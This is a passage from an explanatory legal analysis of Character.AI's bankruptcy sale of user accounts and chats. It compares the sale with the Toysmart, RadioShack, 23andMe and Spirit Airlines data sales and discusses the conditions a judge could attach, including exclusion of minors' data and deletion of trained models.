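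The states sided with the dissenters. On 3 August, 44 of them filed a brief against the settlement, according to Computerworld (2000), and Texas and New York objected separately. They argued that any sale of the list to a third party would be an unfair and deceptive practice, and that Toysmart should have to get its customers' permission. The states proposed emailing every affected customer and selling only the records of those who agreed. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Texas Attorney General Privacy Is Not for Sale* explains the property argument behind their position, which is that a bankrupt company can sell only what it owned before bankruptcy, and Toysmart owned the list subject to its privacy promise.

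Judge Carol Kenner never decided who was right. Multichannel Merchant's *Toysmart.com* reports that on 17 August she declined to set conditions for a sale until there was a buyer. Toysmart's lawyers had already rejected offers from Disney and a market-research firm as too low.

In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary, Buena Vista Internet Group, agreed to pay $50,000 to have Toysmart's list of about 250,000 customers destroyed. According to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*, another company had offered more than $100,000 to buy the data. The creditors, who said Toysmart owed them about $25 million, took the smaller sum because the FTC had pledged to revive its lawsuit and more than 40 attorneys general were ready to follow. Their lawyer said they had faced "a long court fight to get not much more money". Judge Kenner approved the payment but didn't let Disney have the list.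 The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that she ordered Toysmart's lawyers to hold it until they had settled all claims against the company, after which it had to be destroyed.

Toysmart's customers therefore got what the policy had promised, but mainly because the list was worth little. Even the higher offer would have covered less than half of one per cent of the creditors' claims. The shop had also closed, so no customer needed the records to keep using it. Character.AI's data is valuable, and its users need their records to keep using the service.

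Warren Agin, a bankruptcy lawyer, pointed out to InternetNews that Toysmart had routinely given customers' addresses to the delivery company UPS. Toysmart's promise, read literally, forbade that too, but nobody minded. So even "never" needs some interpretation, though sharing an address to deliver a toy is much easier to excuse than selling the address.

### From Toysmart to the 2005 statute

Two days after the FTC sued, Senators Patrick Leahy and Robert Torricelli introduced the Privacy Policy Enforcement in Bankruptcy Act of 2000. E-Commerce Times' *Toysmart Flap Triggers Privacy Bill* describes it as an attempt to block sales of consumer information. The senators attached it to a larger bankruptcy reform bill.

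By 2001 it had become the Leahy-Hatch amendment. According to the Congressional Record, a supporter told the Senate that it "permits bankruptcy courts to honor the privacy policies of business debtors". The amendment became law when Congress finally passed the larger bill in 2005, according to an account by the lawyer who drafted the amendment in Law Journal Newsletters (2006).

"Permits" was accurate, because a judge may also approve a sale that breaks the promise. This rule is closer to the FTC's settlement than to Swindle's dissent. Congress also didn't require customers' consent, although the states had asked for it in Toysmart and had more or less won that argument.

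### RadioShack (2015)

RadioShack went bankrupt in Delaware in February 2015. It had told customers that it didn't sell its mailing list. That statement was broader than the sentence the states quote from Character.AI's policy, which covers only sales "for monetary consideration".

RadioShack first withdrew the customer data from a sale that included its shops, then offered it in a second auction in May. CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data* reports that the states based their objections on both its online and in-store privacy policies. Texas, which led the states, also complained that RadioShack's description of the data was inadequate and potentially misleading, according to CBS News' *RadioShack agrees to mediation over sale of customer data*. Oregon, Pennsylvania and Tennessee formally joined Texas at that stage, and the coalition eventually grew to 38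 states.

Apple and AT&T also objected. ArentFox Schiff's *Agreement Reached on Sale of Consumer Data in RadioShack Bankruptcy* explains that both companies said their contracts with RadioShack barred it from selling data about people who had bought their products in its shops. Because they relied on commercial contracts, Apple and AT&T didn't have to argue that a privacy policy is binding.

The states and RadioShack began mediation on 14 May, with a consumer privacy ombudsman taking part, and had an agreement within a week. The company had proposed to sell information about more than 67 million customers. According to SC Media's *RadioShack, state coalition reach terms on sale of customer data*, the deal cut it down as follows:

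- The buyer received seven of the 21 proposed fields of transaction data.
- It received email addresses only for people who had asked for product information in the previous two years.
- Customers could have their details removed from the list.
- The buyer had to follow RadioShack's policy against reselling the information.

The buyer of RadioShack's consumer data got no payment-card numbers, Social Security numbers, birth dates or phone numbers. The Texas Attorney General announced that the remaining data, "the overwhelming bulk" of it, would be destroyed.

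The buyer, General Wireless, was a subsidiary of RadioShack's largest shareholder. It paid $26.2 million for the assets and planned to keep 1,750 shops open under the RadioShack name, according to CNNMoney's *RadioShack sale protects most customer data* (2015). It could run the shops without knowing customers' birth dates, which probably made the concessions easier.

RadioShack had said it didn't sell its mailing list, but part of the list still went to General Wireless in a sale. The states accepted this smaller breach in a settlement that required most of the data to be destroyed. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, called the settlement "a victory for consumer privacy nationwide", which was fair for most of the 67 million customers.

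Judge Shannon approved the agreement on 20 May 2015, according to a New York announcement reposted by PogoWasRight, a privacy blog. Both sides wanted the agreement, so his approval is little guide to how he would read a disputed policy. It does suggest that he would accept a negotiated deal that allows some of the data to be sold.

Character.AI and the states would find a deal like this harder to draft. RadioShack's records were divided into fields, so the negotiators could exclude all the phone numbers at once. In a chat log, a phone number may appear in the middle of a conversation about something else.

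### 23andMe (2025)

When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its privacy statement said that personal data might be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy or a sale of assets. Every version since 2007 had warned customers about such a sale and said the statement's requirements would apply to the buyer. The company added the word "bankruptcy" in 2022.

Yet earlier versions of the same statement also promised that 23andMe "does not sell, lease, or rent" individual customers' information without their explicit consent. Until December 2022, a separate notice for Californians said in bold type, "we do not sell your Personal Information". This makes 23andMe the best comparison for Character.AI, whose policy also combines a sentence about not selling data with a clause about selling the business.

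More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to 23andMe's sale, mostly over privacy. In June, 27 states and the District also sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without customers' consent, according to Global News.

The ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, also had doubts about the sale. His report of 11 June noted that 23andMe had promised on other pages of its website not to share customers' genetic data, and he couldn't say for certain whether a sale would be consistent with the company's policies. He also couldn't rule out that it would violate state genetic-privacy laws. He recommended that 23andMe get each customer's express consent before transferring their data. Failing that, he proposed that the buyer could hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed.

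#### The bid and the buyer's commitments

Bidding for 23andMe opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with $256 million, but lost a final round to TTAM Research Institute, which offered $305 million. TTAM was a new non-profit run and funded by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder and former chief executive.

TTAM agreed to adopt the privacy policy that was in force on the petition date and to let customers delete their data or leave research for ever. It also made several additional commitments:

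- It would obey privacy laws even where its non-profit status might exempt it.
- It would not share personal information with insurers.
- It would accept limits on selling the data later, including in a bankruptcy of its own.
- It would pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring.
- It planned to set up an independent privacy advisory board within 90 days of closing.

Many states then settled or dropped their active opposition. Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, said in *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025) that the coalition had secured "substantial privacy protections". The judge noted a dispute about how effective some of the commitments were and whether some states' laws already required them, but he thought they would leave many customers better protected than before. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued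 their opposition.

#### Why the judge approved the sale

Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June. Richards had argued that the "policy" in section 363(b)(1) included everything the company had told customers about privacy, and that each customer's version might depend on when they signed up. Judge Walsh held that the word meant only the formal privacy policy in effect on the petition date, because the clause mainly determines whether a case needs an ombudsman, and a court has to settle that quickly.

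If Judge Shannon took the same view, neither the chatbots' assurances nor Character.AI's earlier policies would count under section 363(b)(1), though they could still matter under consumer-protection law.

Judge Walsh added that the privacy statement would have authorised the sale even if earlier versions counted. Some of those versions contained both the no-sale sentence and the warning about a sale of assets. His remark is probably the best support for Character.AI's reading of its own policy. But he was discussing whether it mattered that the older versions didn't mention bankruptcy, and he didn't explain how to reconcile the two sentences.

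Two differences in wording favour the states. The 23andMe statement said that data might be "sold", whereas Character.AI's clause says only that it may "disclose" certain information. 23andMe had also removed its promise to Californians more than two years before it went bankrupt, so Judge Walsh could treat the revised notice as possibly silent about selling the business. Character.AI's policy may still have said "we do not sell" on the petition date, in which case it was not silent on the point.

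He also considered that customers would deal with the same business and staff under the same policy, and that the main creditors were customers affected by a 2023 data breach. Much of the money from the sale would therefore go to people whose privacy the company had already failed to protect. Character.AI's users can't expect a share of any sale money if Character.AI is right that they aren't creditors.

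Judge Walsh also worried that some customers couldn't opt out by deleting their accounts because they had lost their passwords or died, that TTAM might take the business in an unwelcome direction, and that no court could guarantee the data's safety after the sale closed.

#### The genetic-privacy laws

The five remaining states relied on laws requiring a DNA-testing company to get separate, express consent before it transfers or discloses a customer's genetic data. A general agreement at sign-up wasn't enough. Four of the laws covered transfers to any "person" other than the company's vendors and service providers, and California's covered transfers to a "third party".

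The ruling depended heavily on the deal's structure. 23andMe would first move its assets, including the data, into a new, wholly owned subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Judge Walsh decided that the first step was a transfer, but not to a "person" or "third party" within the meaning of the laws. If those words covered everyone, he reasoned, a company might have to ask all its customers for permission before a new employee could start work. The second step changed who owned the subsidiary, which the laws didn't regulate.

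The states wanted Judge Walsh to look at the result instead. California's lawyer, Bernard Eskandari, told the court, "Everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party," according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025). That description is hard to dispute. Walsh answered that the parties could reach the same result through a reorganisation plan, which wouldn't move the data at all. The plan would cost perhaps $20 million more, and customers would lose TTAM's extra privacy commitments.

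That alternative was also one of his reasons for not requiring opt-in consent. He thought that if he required it, the companies would switch to the plan or the sale might collapse. He also thought the sale would change too little for customers to justify the requirement.

This part of the ruling is of limited help to Character.AI because Judge Walsh acknowledged that a direct sale to a subsidiary of TTAM "would most directly implicate" the consent laws, and Smirks and Pangs is an outside company buying assets directly. If a state privacy law requires consent to transfer sensitive chats, Character.AI would need to structure the sale differently or make a different argument.

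Judge Walsh called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" in the abstract, but said that banning it was up to legislators, who hadn't done so. Laura Coordes, a bankruptcy expert at Arizona State University's law school, told NPR that the case drew attention to how few laws protect genetic privacy (OPB, 2025).

#### After the ruling

California asked three courts to stop the sale from closing, and all three refused within about a week. Judge Walsh refused first. Matthew Schelp, a federal district judge, then found no evidence that Judge Walsh had abused his discretion, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* (2025). The Eighth Circuit refused last, and the sale closed after a temporary pause expired on 12 July, according to Paul, Weiss, one of 23andMe's law firms. California dropped its appeal in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *California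 Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025), so no appeals court ruled on whether Judge Walsh had read the privacy laws correctly.

In July 2026 he ruled against California again, in a dispute over the 2023 breach rather than the sale. The reorganisation plan barred the state from seeking money from 23andMe's successor, although it could pursue other remedies, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026).

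About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing, which kept more data from the buyer than the states' litigation did.

### Spirit Airlines (2026)

Section 363(b)(1) covers customers' data but not employees', as the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines showed.

Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's internal data with a $10 million bid, intending to use the data to train AI models. The purchase excluded Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles but included more than 175,000 employee records, according to George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026). It also included an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages.

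The flight attendants' union objected that "the privacy architecture of this transaction is consumer-facing" (quoted in Hong, 2026). The union had a point, because much of the most sensitive material was about staff. In October the consumer privacy ombudsman praised Spirit and Google for taking "consequential steps" to protect consumers (Law360, *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*).

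The employees had no customer privacy policy to rely on and got their protection by bargaining. Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also agreed to remove identifying details from the rest, let an independent assessor check the work, and not try to identify anyone. These limits were at least as detailed as the ones RadioShack's customers got. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the union withdrew its objection on 9 November and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November.

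### Did objections stop the sales?

Objections usually changed the terms of these sales. Only Toysmart's sale failed, and the company had already closed, so the data was worth very little to it. RadioShack's buyer gave up most of the records, Google gave up the most sensitive ones, and 23andMe's buyer kept the data but accepted limits on what it could do with it. These cases are unusually prominent, but they fit the pattern in Bradley's larger sample.

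The wording of the promise seems to have mattered less than how badly the buyer needed the data. General Wireless could run shops without most of RadioShack's customer file, whereas 23andMe was worth little without its customers' DNA results. Character.AI is closer to 23andMe, because users expect their characters to remember them. Its offer to exclude under-18 users' accounts resembles the concessions in the earlier cases. The states are more likely to win further exclusions and place duties on the buyer than to keep all the chats out of the sale.

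| Company | What its policy said | Objectors | Result | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toysmart (2000) | Never shares data with a third party | FTC; 46 states, which also opposed the FTC's settlement | No sale | Disney's subsidiary paid $50,000 for the list's destruction |
| RadioShack (2015) | Does not sell its mailing list | 38 states, Apple and AT&T | Sale on narrower terms after mediation | Buyer got 7 of 21 transaction fields and some email addresses; the deal required destruction of most of the rest |
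| 23andMe (2025) | May sell or transfer data in a sale of assets | More than 30 states at first, five at the end | $305 million sale with extra privacy commitments | Buyer got the data of customers who had not deleted their accounts |
| Character.AI (2026) | Does not sell data "for monetary consideration"; may "disclose certain information" in a sale of the business | 41 states and the District of Columbia | No ruling as of 6 December | Company proposes to transfer accounts and chats, except those of under-18 users |

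## What would bind the buyer after the sale?

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November sets no privacy or safety rules for after the sale closes. It contains assurances about users' privacy, but Character.AI gave them to the buyer, and they expire at closing, Rijo reports. Unless the auction changed those terms, users will have to rely on the sale order and on the laws that apply to any chatbot company.

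### The contract of 16 November

Eleven days earlier, Character.AI had filed a template for bidders that transferred the assets "as is" and contained no terms on how a buyer must treat users' conversations. The signed contract added "representations" (statements of fact that one party makes for the other to rely on) about privacy consents, age checks, minors and state attorneys general.

If one of these representations proved seriously wrong before closing, Smirks and Pangs could probably refuse to complete the purchase. Users couldn't enforce the contract because they aren't parties to it. The expiry date is normal for a bankruptcy sale, because the seller usually pays out the money and winds up, leaving little to recover in a lawsuit. The representations may be more useful to the states at the hearing, where the states can ask the company to prove what it told the buyer about consent.

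The contract also requires the sale order to approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". In most sale contracts, such a phrase covers landlords and suppliers whose agreements require their consent to a transfer. Here it would also cover the users who wrote the chats and the parents of the youngest users. Judge Shannon can rule that the Bankruptcy Code requires no further consent, but his order can't replace a parent's permission if COPPA requires it.

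The order must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. A family whose child was harmed in 2025 would then have to claim against the bankrupt company. Some protection for the buyer is probably unavoidable, since lawsuits had deterred buyers before the bankruptcy. But the wording is so broad that if Smirks and Pangs leaked a 2024 conversation in 2027 and the user sued over the leak, the buyer might argue that the claim arose from an old "interaction". The judge could prevent that argument by limiting the protection to harm before closing.

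Some users might escape the shield because nobody told them about the sale directly. In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, refused to enforce General Motors' sale order against certain owners of cars with defective ignition switches. The company knew or should have known about the defect but hadn't notified the owners, so they had no fair chance to object. Character.AI chose to tell users through blog posts and links in the app, and someone who deleted the app in 2024 would not have seen them. But the Second Circuit's ruling doesn't bind a Delaware court, and it concerned a dangerous defect that the owners didn't know about.

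The sale order must not impose obligations that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, hasn't agreed to. If the judge adds a privacy condition the company dislikes, it could withdraw or accept the condition and close the sale.

### What the states asked for

In their October notice, the states set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform or its data. Rijo describes four of them:

- The buyer must have effective age checks.
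- It must remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors and lawyers.
- It may not train models on chats beyond what users consented to.
- A user's advertising opt-out must apply to the whole account, so that they don't have to repeat it on each device.

The template of 5 November included none of the nine, according to Rijo. The age checks and the ban on fake therapists would mainly protect people who use the service in future. The training limit would do more for people whose chats are already on the company's servers.

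By late November the states were objecting to the terms of a particular contract. The Illinois Attorney General complained that it didn't require the buyer to honour deletion requests, and that the buyer could share the chats with an affiliate, or pass them to a later owner, without telling the court, the states or the people who wrote them. The buyer would also receive Character.AI's records of who had opted out of advertising, but the contract wouldn't require it to respect those choices.

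The complaint about deletion is right about the contract but too broad about the law. Most comprehensive state privacy laws give residents a right to have a company delete their data, and a company that buys a chatbot service has to obey those laws like any other company. Illinois was not among the 19 states that had passed such a law by March 2025, so its residents have more to gain from a deletion clause in the sale order. The FTC has also taken the view that buying a company doesn't cancel its privacy promises. Its staff told Facebook this in 2014, when it was buying the messaging service WhatsApp.

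Resale is a more serious gap. A venture fund owns Smirks and Pangs, and venture funds normally buy companies to sell them later, so the company may well have another new owner within a few years. If the fund sold the company rather than its data, the chats would stay in the same company, and restrictions on selling data might never apply.

*What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a letter that Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, sent the judge before the company named its bidder. In the letter, dated 12 November, Winters warned that data brokers, advertising-technology companies and surveillance contractors could later abuse the chat logs. He added that the data includes any voice recordings, photos and videos that users uploaded. He didn't ask the judge for a particular order.

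As a fallback, the states demand that any sale leave out children's chats and other sensitive data. But Bot Mutiny quotes North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, as asking the court to block the sale of children's data "while we work through the legal steps necessary to protect this data", which sounds more like a delay than a permanent ban.

Jackson's office also worried that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors. The main limit is the 2025 ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, which the contract doesn't require Smirks and Pangs to keep. Even if the sale excluded every minor's account, the new owner could invite teenagers to open new ones, as long as it followed the chatbot laws.

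### Which accounts would stay behind?

In its 2 December announcement, Character.AI promised that no accounts of under-18 users "or their associated data" would go to Smirks and Pangs "under the terms of the transaction". This is a real concession. The states had demanded something similar on 20 November, so the company probably agreed to it between then and the end of the auction.

The phrase "under the terms of the transaction" suggests that the exclusion is in the final contract, not just in a blog post. But *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* neither quotes the clause nor defines an under-18 user. The two companies could agree to change the exclusion if it is only in the contract, but if it is in the sale order, they would need the judge's permission, and he could penalise a breach. The company has already made the commitment publicly, so it has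 little reason to resist putting it in the order.

#### Finding the minors

The exclusion is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of its users' ages. On 3 December, The News International still described the deal as covering 21 million accounts. The outlet was probably repeating the older figure, since removing the 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18 would leave about 19 million.

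Children who gave an adult's birth date are harder to remove. In October 2025 Character.AI announced a model that estimates users' ages, along with checks by outside firms. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in January that the limit on open-ended chats applied only to users who reported being under 18, and disputed that the company's age checks had solved the problem. If the exclusion covers accounts that the age checks flagged, it should remove many children who lied about their age. But the checks may never have assessed an account that a child abandoned in 2024.

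The company could also exclude accounts whose users' ages are in doubt, and let adults prove their age to get them back. Some adults would find that annoying, and a few would lose their chats because they never saw the request. That seems acceptable because it would keep more children's conversations out of the sale.

#### Adults who wrote as children

An exclusion based on current age would miss chats that today's adults wrote as minors, which the states also want excluded. Even a user who was 14 when Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 will be 18 by the planned closing date.

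The company could fix much of this fairly easily. It presumably has the date of each message and the birth date on each account, so it could leave out every message from before the user's eighteenth birthday. The user's characters would lose access to some old conversations. A user who wanted to keep them could give consent now, as an adult.

#### The data left with the company

Character.AI didn't say what would happen to the minors' data that Smirks and Pangs doesn't receive. Leaving it out of the sale doesn't delete it, so after closing, a bankrupt company with few staff and no product could still hold millions of teenagers' conversations, possibly including some of the most sensitive material in the case.

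Immediate deletion has a drawback too, because Kentucky and others may need the chats as evidence. Judge Shannon could have someone independent store the data securely until the lawsuits end and then destroy it. Judge Kenner did something similar with Toysmart's customer list.

#### What about everyone else?

About nine in ten US accounts belong to users who declared themselves adults, and the exclusion does nothing for them. A promise not to sell personal information protects adults as much as minors, so the concession addresses the states' most emotive complaint but not their claim about the promise.

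For adults, the company relies on its argument that this isn't a sale "to a data buyer", because users need the data to keep their accounts. That is a good reason to transfer a daily user's account, but a poor one to transfer the account of someone who stopped using the service years ago. Smalley reports that Character.AI has 12 million monthly active users worldwide, while the company counts 163 million users in all. If both figures are right, more than nine in ten users aren't active in a typical month, and many of them would probably not notice if their accounts weren't transferred.

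The purchase also includes things that users don't need to continue a story. Rijo reports that these include the accounts through which Character.AI earns money from other companies' ads. A service that depends partly on advertising has a legitimate use for such accounts, so buying them doesn't make Smirks and Pangs a data broker. But the company's business would still give it reasons to use personal data for more than keeping the chats available.

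The company added that the buyer intends to keep up Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards". This is the seller's description of the buyer's intentions, and it is too vague for a user to enforce.

### Models trained on the chats

Smirks and Pangs would get the AI models no matter which accounts were left out of the sale. Training on a conversation changes a model's weights, and deleting the conversation later doesn't undo the change. Jones points out that models may retain personal information from their training data and that people can sometimes extract it. In theory, the buyer's chatbot could contain a child's phone number even if the buyer's database didn't.

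That is why the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude models trained on the sensitive data. The remedy is called "algorithmic disgorgement", and Winters wrote in his letter that there was precedent for demanding it. The states rely on the FTC's settlements with Everalbum and WW International, under which both companies had to destroy models as well as data.

Everalbum told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company kept those photos and used some customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. This case helps the states because it involved a broken privacy promise.

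WW and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC accused them of collecting children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, and the companies agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Kentucky has made similar, unproven allegations against Character.AI.

Both companies could stay in business after losing a model. Character.AI's users talk to its models, so excluding all of them could shut down the service, and users would also lose their characters.

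The judge has less drastic choices, depending on how the company built the models. Character.AI said in 2024 that it would use other companies' language models more, and Kentucky's complaint is about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. If today's models are fine-tuned versions of outside ones, an engineer could fine-tune the originals again without minors' chats. This would cost far less than training a large model from scratch. The sale order could give Smirks and Pangs a deadline to do this and require it to test the old models for private text in the meantime. If the company's records of its training data are as thorough as it told the buyer, they should show which models need the work.

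Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them. He also notes that the European Data Protection Board, the body of European Union privacy regulators, says deleting a model is a possible remedy when personal data has been used unlawfully. A sale order from Delaware wouldn't stop a European regulator from seeking deletion from the new owner.

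### What Judge Shannon could order

The creditors' easiest decision would be to approve the sale as the companies want it. The creditors would get the money around the new year, and active users would keep their characters. Users would bear the risk that Smirks and Pangs, or a later owner, found a new use for their conversations.

Approval with conditions is more likely. The contract lets the buyer refuse new duties, but the auction made a refusal less of a threat. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew, Immersive Holdings could buy instead, and the cash portion of its bid is only $2.2 million lower. But Immersive may want the same protections, and replacing the buyer would take time the company may not have.

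The judge could require the buyer to:

- follow the privacy policy that was in force on the petition date, and get users' express consent before using their old chats in a materially different way;
- honour existing opt-outs, and accept deletion requests from users in every state;
- sell the chats only as part of the platform, to an owner who accepts the same terms;
- tell users by email about the sale and how to delete their accounts, ideally before closing.

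The first condition is the most traditional, but it would protect Character.AI's users less than it protected Toysmart's customers. Character.AI's policy already allows the company to train models on chats and to disclose information when it sells the business, so a buyer that followed the policy could still do both. The states' separate condition on training would therefore be useful, as would a clear limit on resale.

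Email notices would cost little because the company has users' addresses, and they would let people delete their accounts before the transfer. Smirks and Pangs might oppose the idea because 1.9 million 23andMe customers deleted their accounts after that company went bankrupt.

Sale orders also often provide that a buyer remains subject to regulators' powers as the new owner or operator. Such a clause would make it harder for Smirks and Pangs to use the "user interactions" shield against an attorney general investigating how it treats the old chats. The clause shouldn't be controversial, because it mostly confirms duties the buyer would have anyway.

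Conditions can also end the dispute. Delaware told the court that the 23andMe sale "may violate" its genetic-privacy laws but that it wouldn't oppose the sale, given the revised privacy language in the proposed order. Privacy Daily's *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale* (2025) also reports that Alaska withdrew its objection on condition that the final order included terms for Alaskans. Some of the 42 attorneys general could likewise accept a sale on conditions here, particularly those who care most about the children's accounts.

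It is unclear what Lucy Thomson, the consumer privacy ombudsman, has recommended. She objected to the choice of Smirks and Pangs until the company named its backer, so she seems willing to challenge the deal. If she follows most earlier ombudsmen, she will want the buyer to run the same kind of business and keep to the old privacy policy. Her advice would be more useful if it also covered dormant accounts, the models, and chats that adults wrote as children, since the Toysmart conditions don't deal with these.

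#### Excluding data or asking for consent

The judge could exclude more of the data. Removing everything that users wrote as minors would mostly require comparing dates, but removing all "sensitive" chats would be much harder, because software would have to guess which conversations were about a real illness and which were fiction. Some users would lose conversations they valued, and the software would miss some that others most wanted to keep private.

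Asking users for consent avoids the guessing. Barnes & Noble's objection in the Borders case, that most customers would never reply, is weaker for a chatbot app whose users typically spend two hours a day on it. Smirks and Pangs could show each user a consent screen at the next login. The chats of people who never return could stay in storage until a set date and then be deleted. Neil Richards, the ombudsman in the 23andMe case, proposed a similar arrangement.

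This would be the best outcome for most users. The contract requires an order without further consent, so the buyer would have to give up that term. The cost to creditors should be modest, because people who have left the service don't watch ads or pay for subscriptions, though their chats could still be valuable for training models. If Smirks and Pangs insisted on a large discount for losing those chats, that would cast some doubt on the company's claim that the data is moving only so that users can keep their accounts.

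#### Refusing the sale

Judge Shannon could also refuse the sale, but that would leave the chats with a company that says it is short of cash. Rijo reported that buyers were hard to find before the bankruptcy. The auction drew at least two bidders, but both wanted the platform, so a ruling that no buyer could have the accounts would mean rejecting both bids. Creditors might then be left with little more than Disney's $20 million.

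If Character.AI closed, users could lose the service and still not get their privacy, because their chats would remain part of the bankrupt company's property and someone might try to sell them later without the platform. That would be much closer to the sale to a data buyer that the company denies making. Refusing the sale would protect users properly only if the judge also ordered the company to delete the data or store it securely.

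A short pause, as Jones suggests, would be less risky. The contract sets a 31 December closing deadline, but the parties could extend it. A few weeks might be enough to check the training records and the age data, though the company would have to find the money to keep running.

### Undoing the sale

If the states lose at the hearing, they will have to act quickly. Under section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code, a sale to a good-faith buyer remains valid even if a higher court later reverses the order approving it, unless a court had put the sale on hold during the appeal. This protection applies even if the buyer knew about the appeal when the sale closed. Congress wanted bidders to feel safe because they would pay less for assets they might have to return years later.

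A sale order normally takes effect after 14 days, although the judge can shorten or waive that period. If he approved the sale on 8 December and kept the full 14 days, the companies could complete it from 22 December. The states would need a stay, a court order that puts the sale on hold, before then or soon afterwards. To get one, they would have to show that they had a good chance of winning the appeal and that they would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. Such harm should be fairly easy to argue, because a buyer can copy chats or train on them within days. But California also had a strong argument about irreparable harm in the 23andMe case, and three courts refused to stop that sale.

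Section 363(m) doesn't end every appeal. In *MOAC Mall Holdings v. Transform Holdco* (2023), the Supreme Court held that it doesn't take away a court's power to hear the case. The Third Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Shannon, asks whether the change the losing side wants would affect the validity of the sale. Taking the chats back from Smirks and Pangs almost certainly would. It's less clear whether adding a privacy condition would, but the buyer would argue that it had set its price based on the original terms.

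The states could also question whether the buyer acted in good faith. In *Abbotts Dairies* (1986), the Third Circuit sent a sale back to the lower court because the bankruptcy judge hadn't ruled on the buyer's good faith. It was concerned about possible collusion, partly because the buyer had offered the bankrupt company's chief executive a lucrative job. That makes the states' complaint about Character.AI's top lawyer more relevant, since the original contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire that lawyer. The requirement may be innocent, since any new owner would want someone who understood the company's legal problems. The competing bid from Immersive also suggests that the auction was genuine, so Judge Shannon will probably find good faith unless the states have evidence of a private bargain.

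The protection covers the purchase, not what the buyer later does with the data. Attorneys general could still sue Smirks and Pangs if it misused the chats, and the bankruptcy court could enforce any privacy conditions in its sale order. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Travelers v. Bailey* (2009) that bankruptcy courts may interpret and enforce their own earlier orders. The states therefore have good reason to get their conditions into the sale order before closing, even if they expect to appeal.
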